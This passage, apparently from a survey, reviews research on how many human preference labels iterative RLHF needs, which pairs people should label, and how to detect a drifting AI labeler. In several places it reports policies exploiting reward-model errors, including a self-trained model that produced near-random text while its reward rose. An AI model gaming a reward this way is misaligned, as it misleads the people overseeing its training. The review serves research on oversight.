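The other omission is that training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. The error on the policy's answers can therefore be high even when the average error is low, as in the earlier example with 100 equally good answers. The bias b may also grow as the policy learns new ways to exploit the labeler, in which case no fixed human share keeps the error within a fixed bound.

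*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, a 2026 paper, describes earlier work on models that retrain on their own outputs after human feedback or a reward model has filtered them. This retraining implicitly optimizes for the preferences behind the filter, which can prevent collapse. People can therefore steer training without supplying much of the text it uses. When a reward model does the filtering, though, training optimizes for that model's scores, including its mistakes.

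## How many human labels experiments have needed

The theories in the previous section put the share of human data needed anywhere from just above zero to almost all. Experiments give a narrower range, and many got good results with 1% to 10% human data. But few test a loop in which people label the policy's new answers every round, so most of the evidence comes from related problems.

### The first hundred examples

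Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, studied four datasets for fact checking, where a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and four for answering questions about a passage. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write synthetic examples from the same passages, with a few human examples in its prompt. They then trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number fixed so that each synthetic example replaced a human one.

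Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. Training sets of 5,000 examples that included 125 human ones reliably produced better results than sets with none. Accuracy also fell as the synthetic share rose when models were tested on a dataset not used in training, so the human examples did more than teach the model one dataset's quirks.

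Ashok and May then estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. The median was 237 for FEVER, 6,006 for ROPES, 16,905 for WANLI and 36,901 for FairyTaleQA. They warn against taking these numbers literally. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples, so a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in the number of examples.

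This experiment used a single round of training, so no labeler could inherit errors from an earlier one. People also supplied whole examples, not just comparisons. The result is good evidence that the first few human examples help far more than later ones, but it does not show that a 2.5% human share would keep iterative training from drifting.

### Small labeled sets over several rounds

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 2,000 labeled preference pairs, 3.3% of the UltraFeedback dataset. They then ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote two answers, and the one whose probability had risen more since before preference training was labeled as preferred. Kim and colleagues also softened the labels on the 10% of pairs that looked least certain.

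After three rounds, Kim and colleagues' model won 21.13% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, while a model trained with DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone won 7.68%. Zephyr, which started from the same base model and trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels, won 10.03%. But Kim and colleagues' model learned from its own answers, which helps regardless of who supplies the labels, while Zephyr learned from other models' answers. Correcting for length also narrows the gap, to 15.39% against Zephyr's 11.75%.

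The more useful experiment varied the number of starting labels and measured the results after two rounds:

| Starting labels | Win rate, DPO on these labels only | Win rate after two rounds | Length-controlled win rate after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 (0.8%) | 5.53% | 11.34% | 10.36% |
| About 1,000 (1.7%) | 5.49% | 13.72% | 12.36% |
| 2,000 (3.3%) | 7.68% | 19.94% | 16.23% |
| About 6,000 (10%) | 9.32% | 23.79% | 18.52% |

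Results kept improving with more starting labels up to the largest set tested, so a few percent was enough for a good result but not the best one. The smaller gains may be partly luck, since three draws of 2,000 labels gave length-controlled win rates from 13.77% to 16.38%.

GPT-4 made the starting labels that Kim and colleagues call human, and it also made DICE's. As in Yuan and colleagues' design, the labels entered training only at the start. The experiment therefore shows how far a small set of good labels can spread in two or three rounds, but it was too short to show whether the labeler would drift later.

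In Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the human data return every round. One copy of a model writes questions and another learns to solve them, with the majority vote among its answers serving as the correct one. Human examples appear in the question writer's prompt and, with extra weight, in the solver's training. They came from a collection of 232,000 questions mined from the web, so 1% is about 2,300 examples and 5% about 11,600. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

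| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Self-play without human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Self-play with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| Self-play with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Separate method using all 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The step from no human labels to 1% combines two changes, because the new method also selects questions of medium difficulty. The step from 1% to 5% is a better test of the labels, and it added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. A rival method that built its questions from ordinary documents, without labeled examples, scored 51.4 and 55.4. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any outside text that keeps the questions varied, not from human labels in particular.

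Other experiments in mathematics reward the model for correct answers on a labeled part of the data and for confidence or self-agreement on the rest. *TraPO* (2025) came close to the performance of full supervision with 10% of the labels. *DE-Venus* (2026) compared seven such methods and found that the best one, with 10% of the labels, beat the fully supervised baseline. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that small models collapsed when trained without verified answers and stopped collapsing when those answers were restored. One of them, with 125 million parameters, solved 40.1% of a set of word problems after training on verified answers alone and 44.3% after training on those answers plus extra data judged by a model.

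These results probably underestimate how many human labels preference training needs. The correct answer to a math problem stays correct however much the policy changes, so the same labeled 10% can guide every training step, but preference labels become less useful as the policy's outputs change. None of these experiments varied the number of new human preference labels added in each round, so they don't show how many a developer would need.

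### People check a few pairs, and models label millions

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels mainly to guide an AI labeler. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The number may be much lower, since the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all.

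The first stage ran for eight rounds:

1. A reward model trained on AI-labeled pairs, and the researchers tested it on the human-labeled ones.
2. Where it made mistakes or had little confidence, a search found similar pairs in the unlabeled pool.
3. A group of language models labeled those pairs, with up to eight similar human-labeled examples in the prompt.
4. People labeled more pairs, and the cycle repeated.

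Nobody labeled anything by hand in the second stage. A reward model trained only on human labels was used to help decide which of the millions of remaining pairs to keep.

To separate the contributions, Liu and colleagues tested several ways of filtering the first round's data. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without examples.

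The benefit of human labels depended heavily on how people made them. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had a description of what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. Under the full procedure, which let them use search engines and language models but required them to make the final judgment, it was 3.2 points. The labels that produced the largest gain were therefore partly the product of AI assistance, and a developer who buys quick, unaided judgments is unlikely to see the same improvement.

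The pairs came from a fixed public pool, and no policy was learning to exploit the reward model between rounds. Liu and colleagues later trained policies against the finished models, with good results, but did not test whether the human labels would remain adequate after several rounds of such training. RLTHF's estimate that people need to do only 6 to 7% of the labeling also depends on choosing the pairs well, which the next section covers.

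### Prices and a budget

According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, one human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from an AI model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. Liu and colleagues estimate that their human labels cost only $0.10 to $0.70 each, but they ran their own annotation team, and some of the researchers labeled without pay. Labeling companies also sell in bulk, and Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000.

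Suppose a developer needs 10,000 labeled pairs in each of five rounds and pays $5 for a human label and one cent for an AI label:

| Human share | Human labels per round | Cost per round | Cost of five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $100 | $500 |
| 1% | 100 | $599 | $2,995 |
| 10% | 1,000 | $5,090 | $25,450 |
| 50% | 5,000 | $25,050 | $125,250 |
| 100% | 10,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

When 10% of the labels are human, they account for 98% of the cost. The AI labels are almost free, so the budget determines the number of human labels but not their share. A developer with 1,000 human labels per round could raise their share from 10% to 50% by generating 1,000 AI labels instead of 9,000. That would save only $80 a round, so the main reason to do it would be to limit the AI labeler's influence. Giving the human labels more weight does the same while keeping all the AI labels.

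Whether to do so depends on the kind of error in the AI labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse. If that is right, a developer who spends the last $90 of a round's budget on 9,000 AI labels will get a very precise estimate of the AI labeler's preferences, but the labels will still carry its bias.

### Stopping before the collapse

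Some human labels are more useful for testing the labeling model than for training it. The model's agreement with labels it has trained on doesn't show how well it judges new answers.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* shows that a model can improve without human labels, at least at first. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 17,398 competition math problems and rewarded when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. It initially improved as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

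The researchers held out 1% of the problems, about 174, with their correct answers. Accuracy on this set peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests, so stopping training there would have kept close to the best performance on all of them. Even at its peak, though, the model reached only about 75% of the final performance achieved by training on correct answers.

This collapse was easy to detect with a small held-out set because it was large and sudden, and a program could grade the same 174 problems at every checkpoint without human judges. With preferences, people have to judge the new answers each time, and a labeler that gets slightly worse every round is much harder to detect.

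### How many labels it takes to notice drift

Suppose the AI labeler used to be wrong on 10% of pairs, and the developer wants to know if its error has risen to 15%. People label a random sample of the current round's pairs, and the developer counts how often the AI labeler disagrees. The standard formula for the sample size is

n = [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. Setting z₁ to 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.15,

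n = [ (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 252

So about 250 labels are enough, and roughly 33 or more disagreements would raise the alarm. At $5 each, they cost $1,250 per round.

This assumes that the human labels are correct. If people mislabel 20% of pairs at random, a labeler with a true error rate of 10% will disagree with them on 26% of pairs, and one with an error rate of 15% on 29%. The five-point rise has shrunk to three points against a noisier background:

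| Error rises from 10% to | Labels needed if people are always right | Labels needed if people are wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,470 | 8,340 |
| 15% | 250 | 1,350 |
| 20% | 70 | 345 |

The right-hand column is closer to ordinary preference labeling, given how often Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed. Having three people vote on each pair would reduce the number of pairs needed from 1,350 to about 620, but would take 1,860 labels. Detecting a change therefore takes fewer labels if each pair is labeled once, although some repeated labels are still needed to measure how noisy people's judgments are.

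The calculation also assumes that the old error rate is known. If the developer has to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 540 labels even when people are always right. With a 5% false-alarm rate per round, a labeler that never changes has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm in ten rounds.

The sample needs to be random, because pairs chosen for the labeler's uncertainty will exaggerate its error rate, possibly by a different amount each round. However, a random sample gives little information about rare topics. If 5% of prompts are medical, a sample of 250 will contain only about 12 or 13 of them.

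Once the developer has recorded the result, they can add most of these held-out labels to the training set. The next round needs a new sample anyway, because the policy's answers will have changed. Nie and colleagues got their "before" figures this way, by testing the reward model on each batch just before training it on that batch.

### Correcting an average

A developer often wants to know an average over a whole round, such as how often people would prefer the new policy's answers to the old one's. Human labels alone give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, and AI labels give a precise but biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines them. The AI labeler judges a large set of N pairs, people and the AI labeler both judge a separate random sample of n pairs, and the estimate is

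average AI label on the N pairs + average of (human label − AI label) on the n pairs

The second term measures and removes the AI labeler's bias. The result is unbiased with respect to human judgment no matter how poor the AI labeler is, as long as both sets come from the same prompts and policies.

For example, a win for the new policy might count as 1 and a loss as 0. The AI labeler prefers the new policy in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On a further 400 pairs, the AI labeler prefers it in 61%, but people prefer it in only 54%. The correction is therefore −7 points, which lowers the estimate from 62% to 55%.

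Its precision depends on how often the two disagree. The variance is approximately

Var(AI label)/N + Var(human label − AI label)/n

If the human and AI labels disagree on 60 of the 400 pairs, or 15%, the second variance is 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.145, and the 95% margin of error is about 3.9 points. The 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 54% with a margin of 4.9 points. Adding the AI labels therefore makes the 400 human labels as informative as about 640 human labels alone.

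Here, the combined estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only if the disagreement rate is below about 25%. Liu and colleagues found that language models working without human guidance disagreed with the team's verified labels on 25% of objective pairs and 37% of subjective ones, so this simple form of the method would have gained nothing. With human guidance and similar labeled examples in the prompt, disagreement fell to 7% and 16%, low enough to help. A refined version of the method avoids losing precision by giving the AI labels less weight when they predict human labels poorly.

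Even a precise corrected average leaves the 10,000 individual AI labels unchanged. If the AI labeler favors padded answers, a policy trained on those labels will still learn to pad. One could apply the same correction to the training loss, but a large network might memorize the 400 human-labeled pairs and learn the bias from the rest.

The amount of human data needed therefore depends on its purpose. Measuring drift takes a few hundred to a few thousand labels on randomly chosen pairs per round, almost regardless of how many pairs the round contains, because it only requires estimating an average. Correcting the labeler takes more, since the labels have to cover each kind of answer it misjudges. Kim and colleagues' results were still improving at 6,000 human labels, and Liu and colleagues' general-purpose reward models relied on perhaps 100,000. Training the policy takes the most labels,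 tens of thousands even in these small experiments, but a reliable AI labeler can supply most of them.

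## Choosing which comparisons people label

When people label randomly chosen pairs, most of their work confirms labels that the AI labeler already had right. Suppose that, in some group of pairs, the AI labeler is right on a fraction a and people are right on a fraction h. Replacing 100 AI labels in that group with human ones then adds 100 × (h − a) correct labels on average. Most methods for choosing pairs target groups where a is low, but few account for h, although people also find some pairs hard.

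### Relabeling where the AI labels look wrong

*RLTHF*, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, finds likely mistakes with a reward model trained on the AI's own labels:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair in a dataset, following a written description of a good answer.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. For each pair, the reward model scores both answers. The margin is the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected. The method ranks all pairs by this margin.
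4. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking, where the margin is small or negative. At the very bottom, where the reward model contradicts GPT-4o most strongly, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times (amplification), and on AI labels from the upper part of the ranking. The method leaves out the doubtful AI labels below a cutoff (back-off).
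6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat with the new reward model. The last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

A reward model trained on partly wrong labels can be used to find the wrong ones, as long as they are exceptions to the patterns in most of the labels. The model learns those patterns, so labels that break them get low margins.

By default, the researchers ran the loop on a random quarter of the data, had 4% of that quarter labeled per round, and repeated each human label four times. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the full dataset. On TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of summary comparisons, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. On HH-RLHF, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen labels, and on TL;DR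 it was 5.3 times as large.

Policies trained on the relabeled HH-RLHF data beat their starting model in 58.1% of comparisons. The rate was 52.5% when people labeled a random selection of the data and 55.7% when they labeled all of it.

The researchers then removed parts of the method, using the weaker GPT-4o mini for the first labels:

| Version | HH-RLHF accuracy after five rounds | TL;DR accuracy after five rounds |
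|---|---|---|
| First AI-trained reward model, for comparison | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The third row casts doubt on how much of the gain comes from choosing the right pairs. Without amplification and back-off, five rounds of targeted labels added about one point. Random labels added about as much on HH-RLHF in the main experiment, judging by the 15.9-fold difference. The researchers describe that random baseline as simply mixing human labels with the AI ones. They did not test random human labels with amplification and back-off, so much of the method's large advantage over random choice may come from how it weights labels.

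Repeating each human label a moderate number of times worked better than repeating it eight times or using it only once. The researchers recommend starting with strong amplification and back-off, then reducing both as human labels accumulate. Collecting the labels over several rounds beat collecting them all at once by up to 4.2 points, but rounds of 4% and 8% did about equally well.

The researchers collected no new labels for these experiments and instead used the two datasets' existing human labels, after altering some of them. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They wanted to remove annotation errors, and policies trained on the altered labels did win more often. But the altered labels already match one reward model's predictions, which probably makes them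 easier for another to learn. People often disagree about which answer is better, so accuracy near 90% would be surprising with ordinary new labels. The answers also stayed the same throughout, so the results apply to cleaning an existing dataset, not to keeping up with a changing policy.

### Close pairs or clear ones

Statistical theory favors labeling close pairs. Reward-model training usually assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

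p = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the answers' true scores. The information one label gives about d is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a tie, 0.09 if people choose A 90% of the time, and 0.01 if they choose it 99% of the time. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on this intuition and proves a bound on the number of labels that such a strategy needs.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which close pairs worked best. A Llama 3 8B policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs. The margin of a pair was the difference in how much earlier training had raised the two answers' log-probabilities. Training on the pairs with the smallest margins beat training on random pairs, which beat training on the pairs with the largest margins. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels,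 the policy kept improving with small-margin pairs, while with random pairs it improved for a round or two and then got worse.

Yang and colleagues also tried using more of the budget in early or late rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 13.5% when the number of prompts fell from round to round, 13.1% when it stayed constant and 12.1% when it rose. The constant schedule scored slightly higher with the reward model that supplied the labels, so the only clear lesson is not to save most of the budget for the end.

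Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached the opposite conclusion about margins. They collected answers from 30 language models to each prompt, predicted every answer's score along with the uncertainty of the prediction, and had a language model label one pair per prompt. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy and a reward model on the pairs that each rule had selected. The table shows the gain in average benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

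| Which two answers to compare | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Answers from a large and a small Qwen model, with no labeling | +0.137 | +0.100 |

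Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the rules that favor large gaps produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone produced a worse policy than choosing them at random, and a reward model that was no better. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 between reward models as noise.

The conflict probably arises because the answers came from different sources. Yang and colleagues' pairs came from a single policy, so a large margin meant that earlier training had already separated the two answers. The 30 models in the later experiment differed greatly in ability, so a large gap meant a strong answer next to a weak one, which gives DPO a clear contrast to learn from. But people hardly need to label such pairs. The method in the last row of the table, which labels the larger Qwen model's answer as the better one, produced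 the best policy. An AI labeler can also judge clear pairs, so they can be excellent training data and still be a poor use of human labels.

A person's judgment of a close pair may be informative, but the pair is awkward to train on. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes using DPO only for the easier pairs and training the policy to imitate the chosen answer in the harder ones. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that models of different sizes, trained on different subsets of the data, learned pairs in much the same order. A developer may therefore be able to identify difficult pairs with a trial run that uses little compute.

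### Missing data or real disagreement

A reward model may give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred because it has seen too few similar pairs, in which case more labels would help. But people may also be evenly split, and more labels would then only confirm the tie.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) try to tell these cases apart by training 100 small networks on top of one reward model, each from different random starting weights. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers request a label on the pair where the 100 predictions vary most. If every network gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero and the pair is skipped. If half the networks predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, so the pair is a good candidate.

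One prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

This method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a policy trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The ordinary policy's labels were all for the starting model's answers, so part of the tenfold reduction comes from labeling the current model's answers. Asghari and colleagues also report large gains from the choice of pairs. The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with random variation to imitate human choices.

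*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, found no consistent advantage for targeted selection over random selection in online DPO, where the policy writes new answers throughout training. In its tests, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, targeted selection made each cycle of labeling and updating take about 20 times as long.

Targeted selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma 2B, in training for harmlessness. With random selection, some runs lost much of their general ability, and the average drop on standard benchmarks was 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge. With targeted selection, the average stayed within half a point of the starting level. But Oh and colleagues' selection rule first picks the prompts with the most varied answers and then the pairs with the largest margins. Pairs with the largest margins did worst for Yang and colleagues,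 which is a reason to doubt that rule more than targeting in general.

Real people have rarely supplied the labels in these tests. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) included crowdsourced human comparisons for simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot hand, and none of the methods did better with targeted labels than with random ones. None of them predicted the human labels well, so the test is weak evidence about how targeting would work with a better reward model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that savings measured with a simulated labeler will carry over to people.

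Human disagreement is one likely reason. Yang and colleagues' policy ranked only about 55% of its closest pairs correctly, but people also find it hard to compare two answers from one policy. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on 65% of such comparisons. Suppose people are right on 65% of the closest pairs and the AI labeler on 55%. Replacing 100 AI labels with human ones then adds 10 correct labels. If people are right on 90% of some clearer pairs and the AI labeler on 75%, the same replacement adds 15. The most uncertain pairs are therefore not always the best ones to give to people.

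On contested questions, the label can also depend on who gives it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment about harm on 18.6% of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing annotators and choosing pairs as parts of the same problem. Giving difficult pairs to more reliable annotators raises h where it is lowest.

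### Concentrating on prompts the model fails

Uncertainty is only an indirect sign of error. Where a program can check answers, a developer can send people exactly the prompts that the model gets wrong. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a training loop that does this. In each round, the model writes several answers to every prompt and a checker keeps the correct ones. If none of the answers to a prompt are correct, the prompt goes to an outside labeler, who writes new answers. The next model trains on the model's correct answers and the labeler's answers.

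The labeler does not have to be very accurate. If at least a fraction β of its answers are right in every round, at most a fraction 1 − β of the failed prompts remain after each round. With β at 20%, no more than about a third of the prompts would remain after five rounds. This argument assumes that the model can fit its training data perfectly and that β does not fall as the remaining prompts get harder. It resembles boosting, which builds an accurate classifier from weak ones by concentrating each new one on earlier mistakes.

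Amin and colleagues tested the idea with Gemma 2 2B on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (MBPP). The untrained version of the same model played the outside labeler, with a fixed number of attempts to spread over the prompts it received. After five rounds, these were the shares of problems solved:

| Training | GSM8K, training problems | GSM8K, test | MBPP, training problems | MBPP, test |
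|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own correct answers only | 49.7% | 37.1% | 62.6% | 32.0% |
| Plus outside answers to random prompts | 54.2% | 42.0% | 59.9% | 33.4% |
| Plus outside answers to failed prompts | 57.4% | 44.6% | 69.0% | 32.8% |

On GSM8K, most of the test improvement came from having outside answers at all, and focusing on failures added another 2.6 points. On MBPP, focusing on failures raised the training score by nine points but did not help on new problems. The same happened with lower-quality outside answers. Amin and colleagues suggest that the MBPP training set, with 374 problems, was too small for the model to learn anything general. A developer with few hard prompts could run into the same problem with human labels.

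The checker does not depend on the model's confidence, so this loop also catches mistakes the model makes consistently. Open-ended preferences have no such checker.

### Mistakes made with confidence

Suppose GPT-4o nearly always prefers the longer answer, even when it is worse. A reward model trained on its labels learns the same preference and gives those wrong labels large margins, so *RLTHF* never shows them to people. The few pairs in which GPT-4o correctly chose a short answer rank lowest, and the method may reverse them. Adding reward models trained on the same biased labels does not help, because their scores will agree.

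The one safeguard in *RLTHF* is that people check a sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. If they often disagree with GPT-4o, the developer rewrites its instructions. This would show if GPT-4o had misunderstood the task, but probably wouldn't reveal a bias that affects a few percent of pairs.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) set aside part of the labeling budget for confident mistakes. It measured a model's confidence on math and physics problems as the share of its eight attempts that reached the same answer. In each round, GPT-5 labeled 300 pairs in place of people, with the correct answers for reference. Some pairs came from the problems with the least consistent answers. The others came from problems that the model answered consistently but that were unlike any it had verifiably solved, as measured by the distance between the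 model's internal representations. By the fourth round, the model's answers to more than 80% of this second group of problems were wrong.

But finding these mistakes did not by itself produce the best model. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on the labels they had selected, it solved 36.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 34.6% for random selection and 39.4% for the best of the other selection rules. The full method reached 43.6% because it also trained on the model's own consistent answers and on newly generated problems. With Qwen3 4B, a much stronger starting model, all five methods scored within 1.3 points of one another on the same test.

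### Splitting 1,000 labels

Having people label randomly chosen pairs is the only way to guard against the AI labeler's confident mistakes without guessing where they are. Suppose a round has 10,000 pairs, and the AI labeler is uncertain about 2,000 of them and confident about 8,000. It is wrong on 40% of the uncertain pairs and 5% of the confident ones, which makes 1,200 errors, or 12% overall. Suppose also that the developer can pay for 1,000 human labels, and that these are always correct.

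| How the developer uses 1,000 labels | Errors found | Estimate of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 120 | 12%, give or take 2.0 points |
| All on uncertain pairs | 400 | None |
| 700 on uncertain pairs, 300 at random from all pairs | 316 | 12%, give or take 3.7 points |
| 700 on uncertain pairs, 300 on confident ones | 295 | 12%, give or take 2.1 points |

Labeling only uncertain pairs finds the most errors, but the error rate among those pairs is 40%, and the developer can't infer from the sample that the overall rate is 12%. The human labels would look the same if the confident pairs were all correct, which would make the overall rate 8%, or if half of them were wrong, which would make it 48%.

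The last row finds more than twice as many errors as random labeling and measures the overall rate almost as precisely. It works because the developer draws at random within each group and knows the size of both groups. The overall estimate is then

0.2 × error rate on uncertain pairs + 0.8 × error rate on confident pairs

Always taking the most uncertain pairs first would break this calculation, since they would not represent the other uncertain pairs.

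Now suppose the policy begins to exploit a flaw in the labeler, and the labeler's error rate on confident pairs doubles to 10%. A developer who collects human labels only on uncertain pairs sees no change. If people label 300 confident pairs instead, the expected number of labeler errors among them rises from 15 to 30. A developer who knows the old rate and raises an alarm at 22 or more errors has about a 95% chance of detecting the change. Human mistakes would again make it harder to detect.

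The 700/300 split is only an example. A developer with a new AI labeler, or a policy that has changed a lot since the previous round, needs more labels on confident pairs because they know less about where the errors are. If those labels reveal a pattern in the errors, such as a preference for long medical answers, the developer can search for similar pairs to label next, as Liu and colleagues did.

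The split also affects training. Each uncertain pair in the last row has a 35% chance of getting a human label, compared with 3.75% for each confident pair, so a reward model trained only on the human labels would be trained on far too many uncertain pairs. For the sample to represent the whole round, each label on a confident pair has to count about 9.3 times as much as one on an uncertain pair. Such large weights make training noisier, so a developer may prefer to use the full weights when measuring error and weights closer to equal when training.

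## When new human judgments fail to correct the model

Collecting labels and choosing pairs well helps only if correct labels on the current policy's answers make the next model better. Sometimes they don't, because the policy's answers determine what the reward model learns next.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Each answer affects the policy's scores in two ways. It gets a score now, and once people have labeled it, it changes the reward model that will score later answers. The sum of the two effects is the effective reward:

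effective reward = current score + ⟨g, I⟩

I is the shift in the reward model's parameters when this answer gets slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to those parameters. Their inner product ⟨g, I⟩ is the change in the policy's average future score from training the reward model on this answer.

Ordinary training uses only the current score because it holds the reward model fixed while the policy trains. To see what that leaves out, suppose the reward model learns from numerical ratings. In simplified form, the missing term is then

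−(score − true value) × s

where s measures how strongly the answer's score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. The term penalizes answers that the reward model overrates and favors those it underrates. For example, if answer A scores 9 but deserves 6, answer B scores 8 and deserves 8, and s is 0.5, the effective rewards are 7.5 and 8. Ordinary training favors A, while a policy that took the next reward model into account would favor B.

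Ignoring this term leads to what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse". They give two explanations for it that don't fully agree. In the main argument, retraining on the exploited answers reinforces the reward model's errors. In an appendix, retraining does correct the error, but by then the policy has moved to another region where the reward model is unreliable. The appendix's explanation is easier to reconcile with correct labels.

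### More labels or a larger reward model

In the main simulation, the policy produced ten numbers instead of text, and the true value of an output peaked sharply at one point. In each of 4,000 rounds, the reward model received five new outputs with exactly correct ratings and trained on a replay buffer, a store of the most recent examples. Under ordinary training, the policy first moved toward the peak and then drifted away, but it reached the peak when the missing term was restored.

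Gauthier and colleagues then varied the size of the buffer and of the reward model, without the correction:

| Reward model | Ratings kept | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 32 units | Latest 1, 50 or 500 | Collapse not reliably prevented |
| Two layers of 32 units | All | Policy approached the peak |
| Two layers of 256 units | Latest 50 | Collapse largely eliminated |

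At five ratings per round, a buffer of 500 ratings covers only the latest 100 rounds, while the full history reaches 20,000 ratings. Collapse also occurred with a linear reward model, which cannot represent a peak no matter how many ratings it is trained on. The failure therefore seems to require a reward model that is too small for the task or that forgets what it learned about earlier answers. Accumulating all the labels is the simplest remedy and is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' results. Gauthier and colleagues did not test restarting the policy.

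### The correction in a language model

Another experiment tested the correction on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about one billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained to imitate one of them. Ordinary training picked the answer with the highest score, and the corrected versions picked the one with the highest effective reward. A frozen copy of the same model, the oracle, stood in for people and preferred answers to which it assigned higher probability.

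One version of the correction consulted the oracle to find out which answers the reward model overrated. The other did without it and used the change in scores at the reward model's last update, since a falling score suggests that the reward model had been too generous. Another language model then compared the trained policies on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers:

| Correction | Wins over ordinary training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
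|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the oracle | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Without the oracle | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

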